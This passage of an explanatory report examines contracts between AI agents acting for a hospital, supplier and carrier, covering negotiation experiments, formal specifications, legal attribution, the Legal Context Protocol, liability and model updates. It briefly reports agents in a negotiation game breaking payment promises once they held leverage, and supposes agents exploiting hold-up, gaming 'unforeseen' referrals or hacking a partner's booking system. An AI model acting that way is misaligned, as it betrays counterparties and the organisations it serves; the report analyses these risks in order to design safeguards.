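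The agents rarely found such deals. Without contracts, no model got both players above what they could have earned alone, and even points contracts achieved this on only 10% of asymmetric boards. This was partly because the promises were not binding. In another version, where players swapped chips immediately, both did better than they could have alone on 20% of these boards without a contract, and on 26% with a points contract.

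Square contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% on asymmetric boards and did not significantly change Red's. In 49% of these contracts, each side paid for the same number of squares. Red's agent gave help without charging for it, despite instructions to maximise its own score, so the even split may be less fair than it looks. In 39% of points contracts, by contrast, only one player received any points from the other.

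In a separate test with GPT-4.1, Red negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when the players could see each other's position and chips, but only 5.1 when they could not. Red always opened the negotiation, and in points contracts it secured about 60% of the points even on boards where neither side had an advantage. A hospital with only one possible supplier should therefore keep that fact out of its agent's messages and try to make the first offer.

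These results come from a small game, with one run per board for most models. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may bargain better. Each agent played against another running the same model, so the experiment does not show what happens when a strong negotiator meets a weak one, which is the case a small supplier has most reason to fear.

### Three ways to draft for a group

A hospital deals with more than one supplier, so someone also has to decide how many texts there will be and who drafts them.

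If every pair negotiates its own agreement, 20 organisations need up to 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 agreements. The real number is lower because not all of them trade with each other, but a carrier that changes its cutoff may still have to renegotiate 19 agreements. The agreements may also conflict. The hospital and the supplier could settle on a handover at 2 p.m. while the supplier and the carrier settle on 3 p.m. Pairwise negotiation lets each pair choose terms that suit them, and it favours whoever can most easily walk away, as Red could. Agents may make 190 negotiations practical, but the people responsible will still not read all 190 agreements.

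A dominant party can instead write one set of terms for everyone. Suppose a hospital chain buys most of the dressings in its region, and the other 19 organisations sign its standard terms. Drafting takes little work, and the terms fit together because they come from one source. But the chain can demand a handover by noon when its own deadline requires one only by 2 p.m. This gives the chain a two-hour margin, and the suppliers pay for the extra morning staff. The suppliers can calculate the quotient to show how much stricter the demand is than necessary, but they may sign anyway if they can't afford to lose the customer.

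The same can happen with technical standards, since organisations join the one that others already use. Schmidt Sciences' funding call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, notes that these network effects drive the adoption of protocols like A2A, and that lock-in makes established protocols hard to replace. It therefore funds research to test and strengthen existing infrastructure rather than build rivals. A small supplier will likewise probably achieve more by asking for a change to one field in the Universal Commerce Protocol than by designing its own protocol.

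Under a shared framework, which Reid and colleagues recommend for organisations that have no common owner, all 20 sign one text written together or through a neutral body. Newcomers and small firms gain most, because they can join with one signature and get the same terms as everyone else. However, changes are slow. If each organisation independently has a 97% chance of accepting an amendment, all 20 will accept it only 54% of the time. Majority voting is faster but lets the majority adopt changes that disadvantage the rest. Firms that can afford to send staff to every meeting will also have more influence over the text.

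The framework can contain terms that must be identical, such as the definition of "received by ward", and terms that protect the weaker side, such as a ban on handover deadlines stricter than the buyer's goal requires. Each company then publishes a contract for its agent, with its own hours and limits. This makes 20 contracts instead of 190, and a program can compose whichever three an order needs. Pairs of companies would negotiate only the price and any exceptions.

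### Turning an agreement into a specification

Language models can now do much of the formal writing. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that AI is removing the historic cost of writing specifications and proofs by hand. But a specification can be formally correct and still differ from what the parties meant. Suppose they agree that "the dressings must arrive by 8 p.m. unless the hospital accepts a later time". Let c be the hour at which the hospital accepts. A model could write this rule in two ways:

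- t_d ≤ 20, or the hospital accepts at some time (c < ∞)
- t_d ≤ 20, or the hospital accepts before the deadline has passed (c ≤ 20)

If the parcel is late and a nurse approves the delay at 9 p.m., the carrier has kept its contract under the first formula and broken it under the second. No checker can determine which formula is right, because both are well formed. The six faulty ZipperGen texts that passed every automatic check had the same kind of fault. The most useful check is probably to generate a run on which the two formulas disagree and ask the manager whether the 9 p.m. approval should count. She can answer that even if she can't read the formulas.

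Rules can also be missing altogether, as they were from ContrAgent's library of contracts.

Models do better when they start from a formal text and a program checks each change. *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (Li, Hou and Yoshida, 2026) describes Syntropy, a system that proposes safe replacements for one party's part of a protocol. Suppose the carrier's agent must receive the address from the hospital, then the parcel's weight from the supplier, and then send a slot. A version that takes the weight first is a safe replacement, because the two messages come from different senders and neither depends on the other. A version that stops accepting the weight could leave the other agents stuck.

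Syntropy checks a model's output twice. While the model writes, a quick test discards any partial output that cannot be completed into a valid replacement. Once the text is complete, a slower test compares it with the original. Like other practical tests of such changes, the slower test rejects some safe replacements.

Li and colleagues trained five open models on examples and tested them on 100 protocols. For the main model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two tests raised the share of grammatical outputs that were valid from 60.4% to 99.2%. With the tests, all five models scored between 95.6% and 99.5%. The tests roughly tripled the number of tokens used. The scores are high partly because the final filter and the scoring are based on the same published method. An unchanged copy of the original also counts as valid.

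Li and colleagues also gave two larger models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same instructions but no special training. Nearly all of their grammatical outputs were valid (99.3% and 95.7%, respectively), but they produced replacements for only 18 and 4 of the 100 protocols, mostly the simpler ones. The smaller, trained models produced at least one for every protocol. A company that wants alternatives to a complicated protocol may therefore do better with a small model trained for the purpose than with a general one.

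Syntropy could help the carrier change its agent without blocking its partners, but it cannot improve on the protocol it starts from. If the original protocol doesn't include consulting the hospital about a substitute dressing, a safe replacement can omit that step too.

### When the text does not foresee the case

Suppose the supplier hands over the dressings on time, but at 4 p.m. the manufacturer recalls the batch because it may be contaminated. The contract requires delivery by 8 p.m. and has no clause about recalls, so the carrier's agent delivers the dressings, the monitor finds no breach, and the payment program releases the money. Everyone has kept the contract, but the ward has received dressings it must not use.

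Adding a clause about recalls fixes this case, but there will be others. Twenty circumstances that may or may not arise, such as a strike, a flood or a closed lift, can combine in more than a million ways (2²⁰). Many clauses are not worth writing. If a problem affects one order in 1,000 and costs €100 when it does, a clause that takes €500 of staff time to agree on pays for itself only after 5,000 orders. Practically all contracts have such gaps, and economists call these contracts incomplete.

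In 2019, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied this idea to AI, arguing that the goal a designer gives an AI system is incomplete in the same way as a contract. Contracts between people work reasonably well despite their gaps because law, custom and common understanding supply unwritten terms. A human driver who hears about the recall knows that he should phone the hospital. An AI system that pursues only its written goal lacks these unwritten terms, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted researchers to build systems that can draw on them as people do. Ciliberto and colleagues cite this work for a limit on their own scheme, which is that enforcement cannot repair an agreement with the wrong terms.

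Today's agents are trained on a great deal of human writing, so many would probably recognise that the recall matters. But the enforcement program has no such training. If the contract makes the carrier liable for every late delivery, even an agent with good judgement has a reason to deliver the box, so the contract has to allow the agent to use that judgement. Several additions can help, though each has a weakness.

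#### Default rules

A default rule applies when the specific terms don't cover a situation. For example, the framework could require that if an authority or manufacturer recalls a product, the carrier holds the parcel, the deadline is paused and the money stays in escrow. The organisations write the rule once, and any pair of them can replace it with a better one. The reviewed templates and reusable modules that Ciliberto and colleagues suggest could include default rules.

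A default will not suit everyone. Holding a parcel is harmless if the hospital has a week's stock, but not if these are the last dressings in the building. The default should therefore be the action that is easiest to reverse, and the party that knows of special circumstances should have to declare them in advance.

#### An agreed expert

Some terms, such as a requirement that a substitute dressing be "suitable for burns", need judgement. In Ciliberto and colleagues' scheme, the parties can appoint an expert when they sign the contract. The expert is a fixed procedure, such as a particular language model with a particular prompt, and its verdict counts as true. It records each answer, so an agent that asks again about the same evidence gets the same result. In their travel example, this stops the agency's agent from asking repeatedly until its partner hotel gets a better rating.

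The recorded answer stands even if it is wrong. An expert that mistakenly approves a dressing will approve it every time, so the parties should test the procedure on known cases before they sign. The procedure also helps only with questions that they foresaw well enough to ask.

#### Asking a person

A contract can handle a case like the recall by letting any agent suspend an action and refer it to a named person at each company when it detects a fact that the terms do not cover. If agents refer 2% of 500 orders a week, staff have ten referrals to review. At 20% they have 100, and they will probably start approving them without looking. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that requiring human approval for every action would defeat much of the purpose of delegation.

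The contract also has to specify what happens if nobody answers at 3 a.m. Holding the parcel is usually safest. But a carrier could then call every busy evening "unforeseen" to gain time, so the parties should count referrals and review any that prove unnecessary.

#### Renegotiation

Agents can also renegotiate while the order is under way, much faster than people can, but the party that is harder to replace at that moment has the advantage. Suppose the carrier already has the dressings in its van at 6 p.m. and asks for another €200 because of the traffic. No other carrier can reach the ward by 8 p.m., so the hospital may have to pay. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

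A version of it occurred in CT-Bench. On some boards, one player controlled the squares next to the goal and no longer needed the other's help. Without a contract, that player broke its promise to pay for the other's move onto those squares 30% of the time, compared with 21% under a points contract, which gave it a share of the other's success. Wyse and colleagues did not allow renegotiation and leave it to future work. Schmidt Sciences lists renegotiation, dispute resolution and "graceful termination" among the problems it wants researchers to solve.

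The hospital can reduce the risk with a rule that the old terms stay in force until both sides sign new ones. The carrier then breaks its contract if it stops the van to ask for more money. In a recall, this rule alone would be harmful, because the old terms require delivery. The parties should therefore let either agent pause an order immediately for safety reasons, but require both signatures and a person's approval for any price change.

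## Tying the specification to the legal agreement and keeping it valid

A monitor can report that the carrier broke a rule, but only the legal agreement can make the carrier liable for it. The specification and the agreement can also give different results for the same order, because a monitor compares a record with a formula, whereas a court considers everything the parties said and did, such as giving consent by phone, as well as duties nobody wrote down.

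### When the monitor and a court disagree

Suppose the hospital orders at noon, the supplier hands over an 18 kg parcel at 12:50, and the ward has it by 7 p.m. Every monitor reports compliance. A nurse then finds that the seals on a third of the packs have failed. The agent contracts cover only times and weight, but the legal agreement describes the goods as sterile dressings, and many legal systems require goods to be of satisfactory quality even if the agreement doesn't mention it. A court could find the supplier in breach. The supplier's best defence would be that its agent contract was meant to list all its duties, so the legal agreement should state whether that is the case.

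The monitor can also report a breach where a court could find none. A flood closes the only bridge at 4 p.m., and the parcel arrives late, at 11 p.m. The handover was timely and the parcel was light, as the carrier's contract assumes, so the monitor reports a breach. But the legal agreement has a force majeure clause, which excuses delays that the carrier could neither foresee nor prevent, so a court could find no breach. If a payment program has withheld the carrier's €40 fee because of the monitor's report, the hospital may be in breach instead.

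### Clauses that connect the two texts

The legal agreement has to settle which text prevails, and it is better to divide the subjects between the two texts than to let one always prevail. The agent contract can be final on the quantities it defines, such as the handover deadline and the weight limit, while the legal agreement governs everything else, including excuses. The hospital might have no remedy for unsterile dressings if the agent contract always prevailed, and the carrier could reopen every missed deadline by arguing about what the parties had intended if the legal agreement always did.

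A clause on evidence can set the legal status of the signed records. For example, a handover time that both companies signed could count as true unless one of them proves otherwise within 14 days. The monitor's verdict should have a weaker status, because it can be wrong about the law even when the record is right. The verdict could be grounds for moving the carrier's fee into escrow, but not for deciding finally who gets it.

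Cancellation periods limit the damage from an agent's mistake. The supplier needs up to half an hour before it can start packing, so an order cancelled within that time costs it little. But a manager who reviews the day's orders at 4 p.m. would be too late to cancel within that time. The parties could allow 24 hours to cancel any order over 100 boxes, and the supplier would not start packing until then unless a person at the hospital confirmed the order sooner.

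The agreement also has to name who decides disputes. Stone distinguishes disputes that code can settle by checking the record, such as whether an agent took a specified action, from disputes over whether the action met the principal's intent. The second kind needs acceptance criteria that the parties fixed beforehand, and an arbitrator if those criteria don't settle it. One dispute may involve both kinds of question. With the late parcel, code can establish that it arrived at 11 p.m. but not whether the flood excuses the delay.

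### Whose act was it?

Suppose the hospital's agent orders 600 boxes instead of 60, and nobody notices for two days. The hospital never wanted the extra boxes, but the supplier received a valid order.

Existing law mostly holds the party that uses an agent responsible for such mistakes. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) cites the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted and which allows electronic agents to form a binding contract without human review. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal held the airline liable for a wrong answer from its chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

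In 2024, the United Nations commission on international trade law, UNCITRAL, adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template for national laws that has no legal force until a country enacts it. Its definition of an automated system includes non-deterministic ones, so it covers agents built on language models. Under Article 7, a system's action is attributed using the procedure the parties have agreed. If they have not agreed on one, the action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not prevent this. The order for 600 boxes would therefore be attributed to the hospital by default. Article 8 deals separately with unexpected actions, and a country's ordinary law on mistakes may also help the hospital.

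Companies do not have to wait for legislation. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, offer clauses that two businesses can put into a framework agreement. The text is a working draft of May 2026 that the European Law Institute has not yet approved. It makes each party bear the effects of its own system's acts, then gives four options for an "unexpected outcome":

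| Option | The order for 600 boxes |
|---|---|
| A | The order does not bind the hospital if it meets the agreed definition of an unexpected outcome |
| B | The hospital promptly objects that it could not reasonably have expected the order, but escapes only if the supplier agrees |
| C | The order does not bind the hospital, which must promptly give notice that it rejects the order, or may choose to accept it |
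| D | As in C, the hospital can reject the order, but it loses that right if it does not give prompt notice |

Option C does not specify what happens if the hospital says nothing, so D is safer for the supplier. "Prompt" also needs a number, or the parties will argue about whether two days was quick enough.

The definition of "unexpected" matters just as much. The draft allows the parties to judge what is unexpected by the limits in their contract, by reasonable expectations, or by the settings the user gave its own system. If they use the user's settings, the hospital could get out of a bad bargain by pointing to a spending limit that the supplier had never seen. A limit in the agent contract, such as 100 boxes per order, is fairer because both sides know it. The supplier's own software can then reject the order for 600 boxes, which avoids a later dispute.

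These options don't fit easily with Article 7. It gives priority to the parties' procedure, but under it the fact that an action was unexpected is not enough on its own to prevent the action from being attributed to a party. A court in a country that enacts the Model Law may have to decide how far an agreement can depart from that second rule. The clauses also bind only the parties, so they would not affect a patient's claim.

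### The Legal Context Protocol

All these clauses depend on knowing which text applied to an order. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers private dispute resolution, and Integra Ledger, a blockchain company, launched a standard for this on 24 June 2026. The AAA's *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists Google, IBM, Circle and Wayfair among the founding contributors.

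The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) asks each company to put a small file at a fixed location on its web domain. According to Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, the preview version of the specification, the file has only one required field, the address of a document with the company's legal terms. Four Pillars, a research firm that examined the files released at launch, reports the same single requirement. Everything else is optional:

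| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1, informational | An agent can find the terms, and going ahead counts as consent |
| 2, provable | A cryptographic fingerprint identifies the exact text |
| 3, signed | The other party signs its acceptance |
| 4, integrated | Links to services such as arbitration, escrow or access to private terms |

The fingerprint prevents a seller from changing the terms during a sale. Suppose the supplier cuts its returns period from 30 days to 7 after the hospital's agent has read the terms but before it pays. At level 2, the supplier sends the fingerprint of its current terms along with the price. The hospital's agent downloads the terms, calculates their fingerprint and compares the two. If even one character differs, the fingerprints won't match, and the agent should stop. If they match, the agent saves a copy of the terms, pays and receives a receipt with the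 same fingerprint. Either side can later prove which text applied, even if it doesn't trust the other's records.

This does not show whether anyone kept the terms. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* states that the protocol (LCP) neither sets terms nor makes an agreement enforceable, and that it does not block a transaction. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) contradicts the last point, describing LCP as halting high-value purchases until a person approves them. The terms can be a PDF that no program can evaluate. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* mentions software that compares what a party promised with what it delivered, but leaves each company to choose and build such a service.

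LCP and an agent contract could therefore complement each other. The supplier could include its agent contract in the terms document, and the fingerprint would establish which version applied to each order. But the supplier and the carrier would each publish their own terms, and a matching fingerprint does not show that the two contracts compose.

In Integra's own implementation, the dispute field leads to AAA arbitration, whose awards Legal Context Protocol describes as enforceable in over 170 countries under the New York Convention. The AAA helps run the standard and could gain business from it, although the dispute field can name any procedure.

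There is little public evidence that LCP is being used. The AAA's account of the launch names contributors but no transactions. Four Pillars, whose author may hold related digital assets, thinks adoption will be easy but sees little to compel it, because LCP helps only in a dispute. OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase, which lead competing commerce and payment protocols, are not founding contributors. Two of the protocols LCP could attach to already have a field for the address of the terms, so their owners could add fingerprints without LCP. LCP could also attach to the payment protocol x402, but demand for x402 is uncertain. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) reports that x402's transaction volumes have "materially tapered off", and raises the question of whether incentives had inflated the early numbers.

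### Who pays when the model is wrong?

Suppose the supplier rents its sales agent from a vendor, which rents the language model from a model provider. The hospital wants the supplier to guarantee the agent's behaviour, and the supplier wants the same guarantee from the vendor, but the vendor refuses because it does not own the model.

An analysis on Mondaq, a website for legal articles, sets out the vendor's case. The vendor buys access to the model on standard terms that it cannot realistically negotiate. It had no part in training the model, cannot test every output, and often learns of changes to the model when everyone else does. If it guarantees the model's behaviour and the model fails, the vendor has to pay its customer but cannot recover the money from the model provider.

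The customer can reply that the vendor chose the model, built a product around it and charges for the whole. The customer has no contract with the model provider and so no easy way to pursue it. Companies have long held their contractors responsible for subcontractors. The same dispute arose in cloud computing, where software firms argued that a failure at their cloud provider was like a power cut. Customers objected, and the firms eventually accepted shared responsibility, which they managed through spare capacity, recovery plans, insurance or higher prices.

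The comparison with cloud computing only partly supports the customer's case. A cloud failure mostly affects a service's availability and security, and a second data centre can take over. A change to a model can alter the service's decisions while leaving it running. This makes the vendor's reluctance understandable, but it also makes a blanket disclaimer worse for the customer, who is paying for those decisions.

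The risk also depends on whether failures happen one at a time or together. Suppose 1% of orders contain an unapproved substitute, and each costs €500 to put right. A vendor with 50 customers, each handling 1,000 orders a month, can expect to pay €250,000 a month, or €5 an order, which it can add to its price. If a change to the model raises the rate to 6% for all the customers at once, the monthly bill rises to €1.5 million. Spreading the risk over more customers does not help when they all use the same model.

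Contracts in 2026 differ on who is responsible for an AI's mistakes. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI developers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for mistakes its AI makes. The Mondaq analysis considers it more realistic for a vendor to promise that its agent will follow an agreed workflow, stay within set permissions and meet measured criteria, though the vendor may refuse to guarantee that every decision will be the best one. The customer would get remedies if the agent went outside those limits, except where the customer's own instructions caused the problem.

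An agent contract makes this division easier to write down. The vendor can guarantee a 20 kg limit whatever model it uses, because ordinary code enforces the limit. For judgements that only the model makes, such as whether a reply counts as consent, the vendor can promise a measured failure rate. The parties can then price the failures within that rate and set a penalty for any excess.

#### The AI Agent Accountability Act

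A bill in the US Congress would add liability that private agreements cannot remove. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend a federal computer crime law to operators that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to build in reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.

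The bill could apply if the hospital's agent broke into the carrier's booking system to get an earlier slot, but it does not cover ordinary breaches of contract, such as delivering the dressings late.

The bill was still a proposal when Dickinson Wright described it on 9 November. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that much of Hawley's party and the White House disagree with his position. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, it will lapse and the senators would have to reintroduce it.

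### One unannounced update

In theory, an updated agent is acceptable if it satisfies the old contract or a refinement of it. But when the evidence of compliance is a measured rate, every model update makes that evidence out of date.

Suppose the hospital places 40 orders a day, and the supplier has promised to substitute without consent on no more than 2% of them. Tests put the rate at 1%. The model provider then retunes the model behind the supplier's agent without telling anyone. The agent now reads replies such as "that brand might do, I'll ask the ward" as a yes, and the rate rises to 6%. The monitor misses this because it relies on the agent's reading of the reply.

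#### Version numbers

On Tuesday the supplier still labels its agent version 4.2, because the supplier has changed nothing. A useful version record would list the model, instructions, tools, surrounding code and agent contract version separately. Even that record would not show this update if the provider kept the model's old name.

The legal effect depends on how the agreement describes the permitted agents. The European Law Institute draft lets the parties list particular systems in an annex or set technical or functional requirements. If the annex names the model as it stood in August, the supplier may have been using an unlisted system since Monday without knowing it. Under a functional requirement, such as at most 2% unapproved substitutes, the agent stopped qualifying because its behaviour got worse. A functional requirement suits language models better, since the agent still qualifies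 after a harmless update.

The draft again offers a choice of consequences. The parties can treat an unlisted system's acts as a breach, or as outside the agreement, which would leave the hospital unsure of its rights on every order since Monday. Under the third choice, which protects the hospital best, the supplier still bears the effects of the acts and must compensate the hospital for losses. The parties can also bar the supplier from excusing those acts as unexpected. This is hard on a supplier that knew nothing of the update, but unlike the hospital, the supplier has a contract with the vendor.

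#### Finding the change and giving notice

The supplier cannot give 30 days' notice of a change it has not heard about. The agreement therefore needs separate notice periods, perhaps ten working days for changes that the supplier plans and one day from discovery for changes made further up the supply chain. The one-day period is useful only if the supplier looks for such changes.

The supplier could run 20 fresh test orders every morning and investigate if two or more fail. At the new failure rate of 6%, each morning's test has a 34% chance of raising the alarm, so the supplier would take about three mornings on average to detect the change. In that time, the agent would send about seven unapproved substitutes. At the old rate of 1%, the test would raise a false alarm about once every two months. A larger daily test would find the change sooner and may be worth running, because simulated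 orders need no packers or vans.

#### Re-testing

The alarm shows only that something may have changed. To restore the promise, the supplier must measure the failure rate again. If the agent handles 149 test orders without a failure, the supplier can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%. But an agent that still fails on 1% of orders would pass this test only 22% of the time. With 1,000 test orders and up to 12 failures allowed, it would pass about 80% of the time, while an agent with a failure rate of exactly 2% would pass less than 5% of the time. The parties should agree beforehand on how many orders to test and how many failures to allow.

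The test orders must include vague replies like the one about asking the ward, because even a thousand plain "yes" or "no" replies would not reveal the fault.

#### Reduced authority and fallback agents

The agent can keep doing some of its work while the tests run. The Mondaq analysis suggests that the customer may reduce an agent's authority or suspend the affected function until the customer approves the change. Here the agent could still accept orders for brands in stock, while a person at the supplier reads every reply about a substitute.

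If the fault affects everything the agent does, the supplier needs a fallback it has already tested. An agent on a different model is less likely to have the same fault, but the vendor would have to test it again whenever that model changed. Clerks with telephones do not depend on any model, but they are slower. If they need two hours from order to handover instead of one, the hospital's cutoff moves from noon to 11 a.m., because the parcel must still leave by 1 p.m. for the ward to have it by 8 p.m. The fallback should therefore have its own agent contract, and the hospital's agent needs to know when that contract takes effect.

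#### Exit

If the agent cannot get back below 2%, the agreement should allow the hospital to leave. The Mondaq analysis lists termination, a refund and help with moving the work elsewhere. The supplier's notice period should match the time needed to replace it. If a new supplier needs six weeks to adapt its systems and complete joint tests, 30 days' notice from the current one could leave the hospital without dressings for 12 days. The hospital may want to leave faster, so its own notice period can be shorter.

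Orders already under way should finish under the terms in force when the hospital placed them. A saved fingerprint would identify those terms. The hospital should keep its order records for as long as anyone can bring a claim. It should also own the test orders it has written, so that it can use them on the next supplier's agent. Once the last order closes, the hospital should revoke its own agent's access to the old supplier's system, or the agent may keep placing valid orders there.
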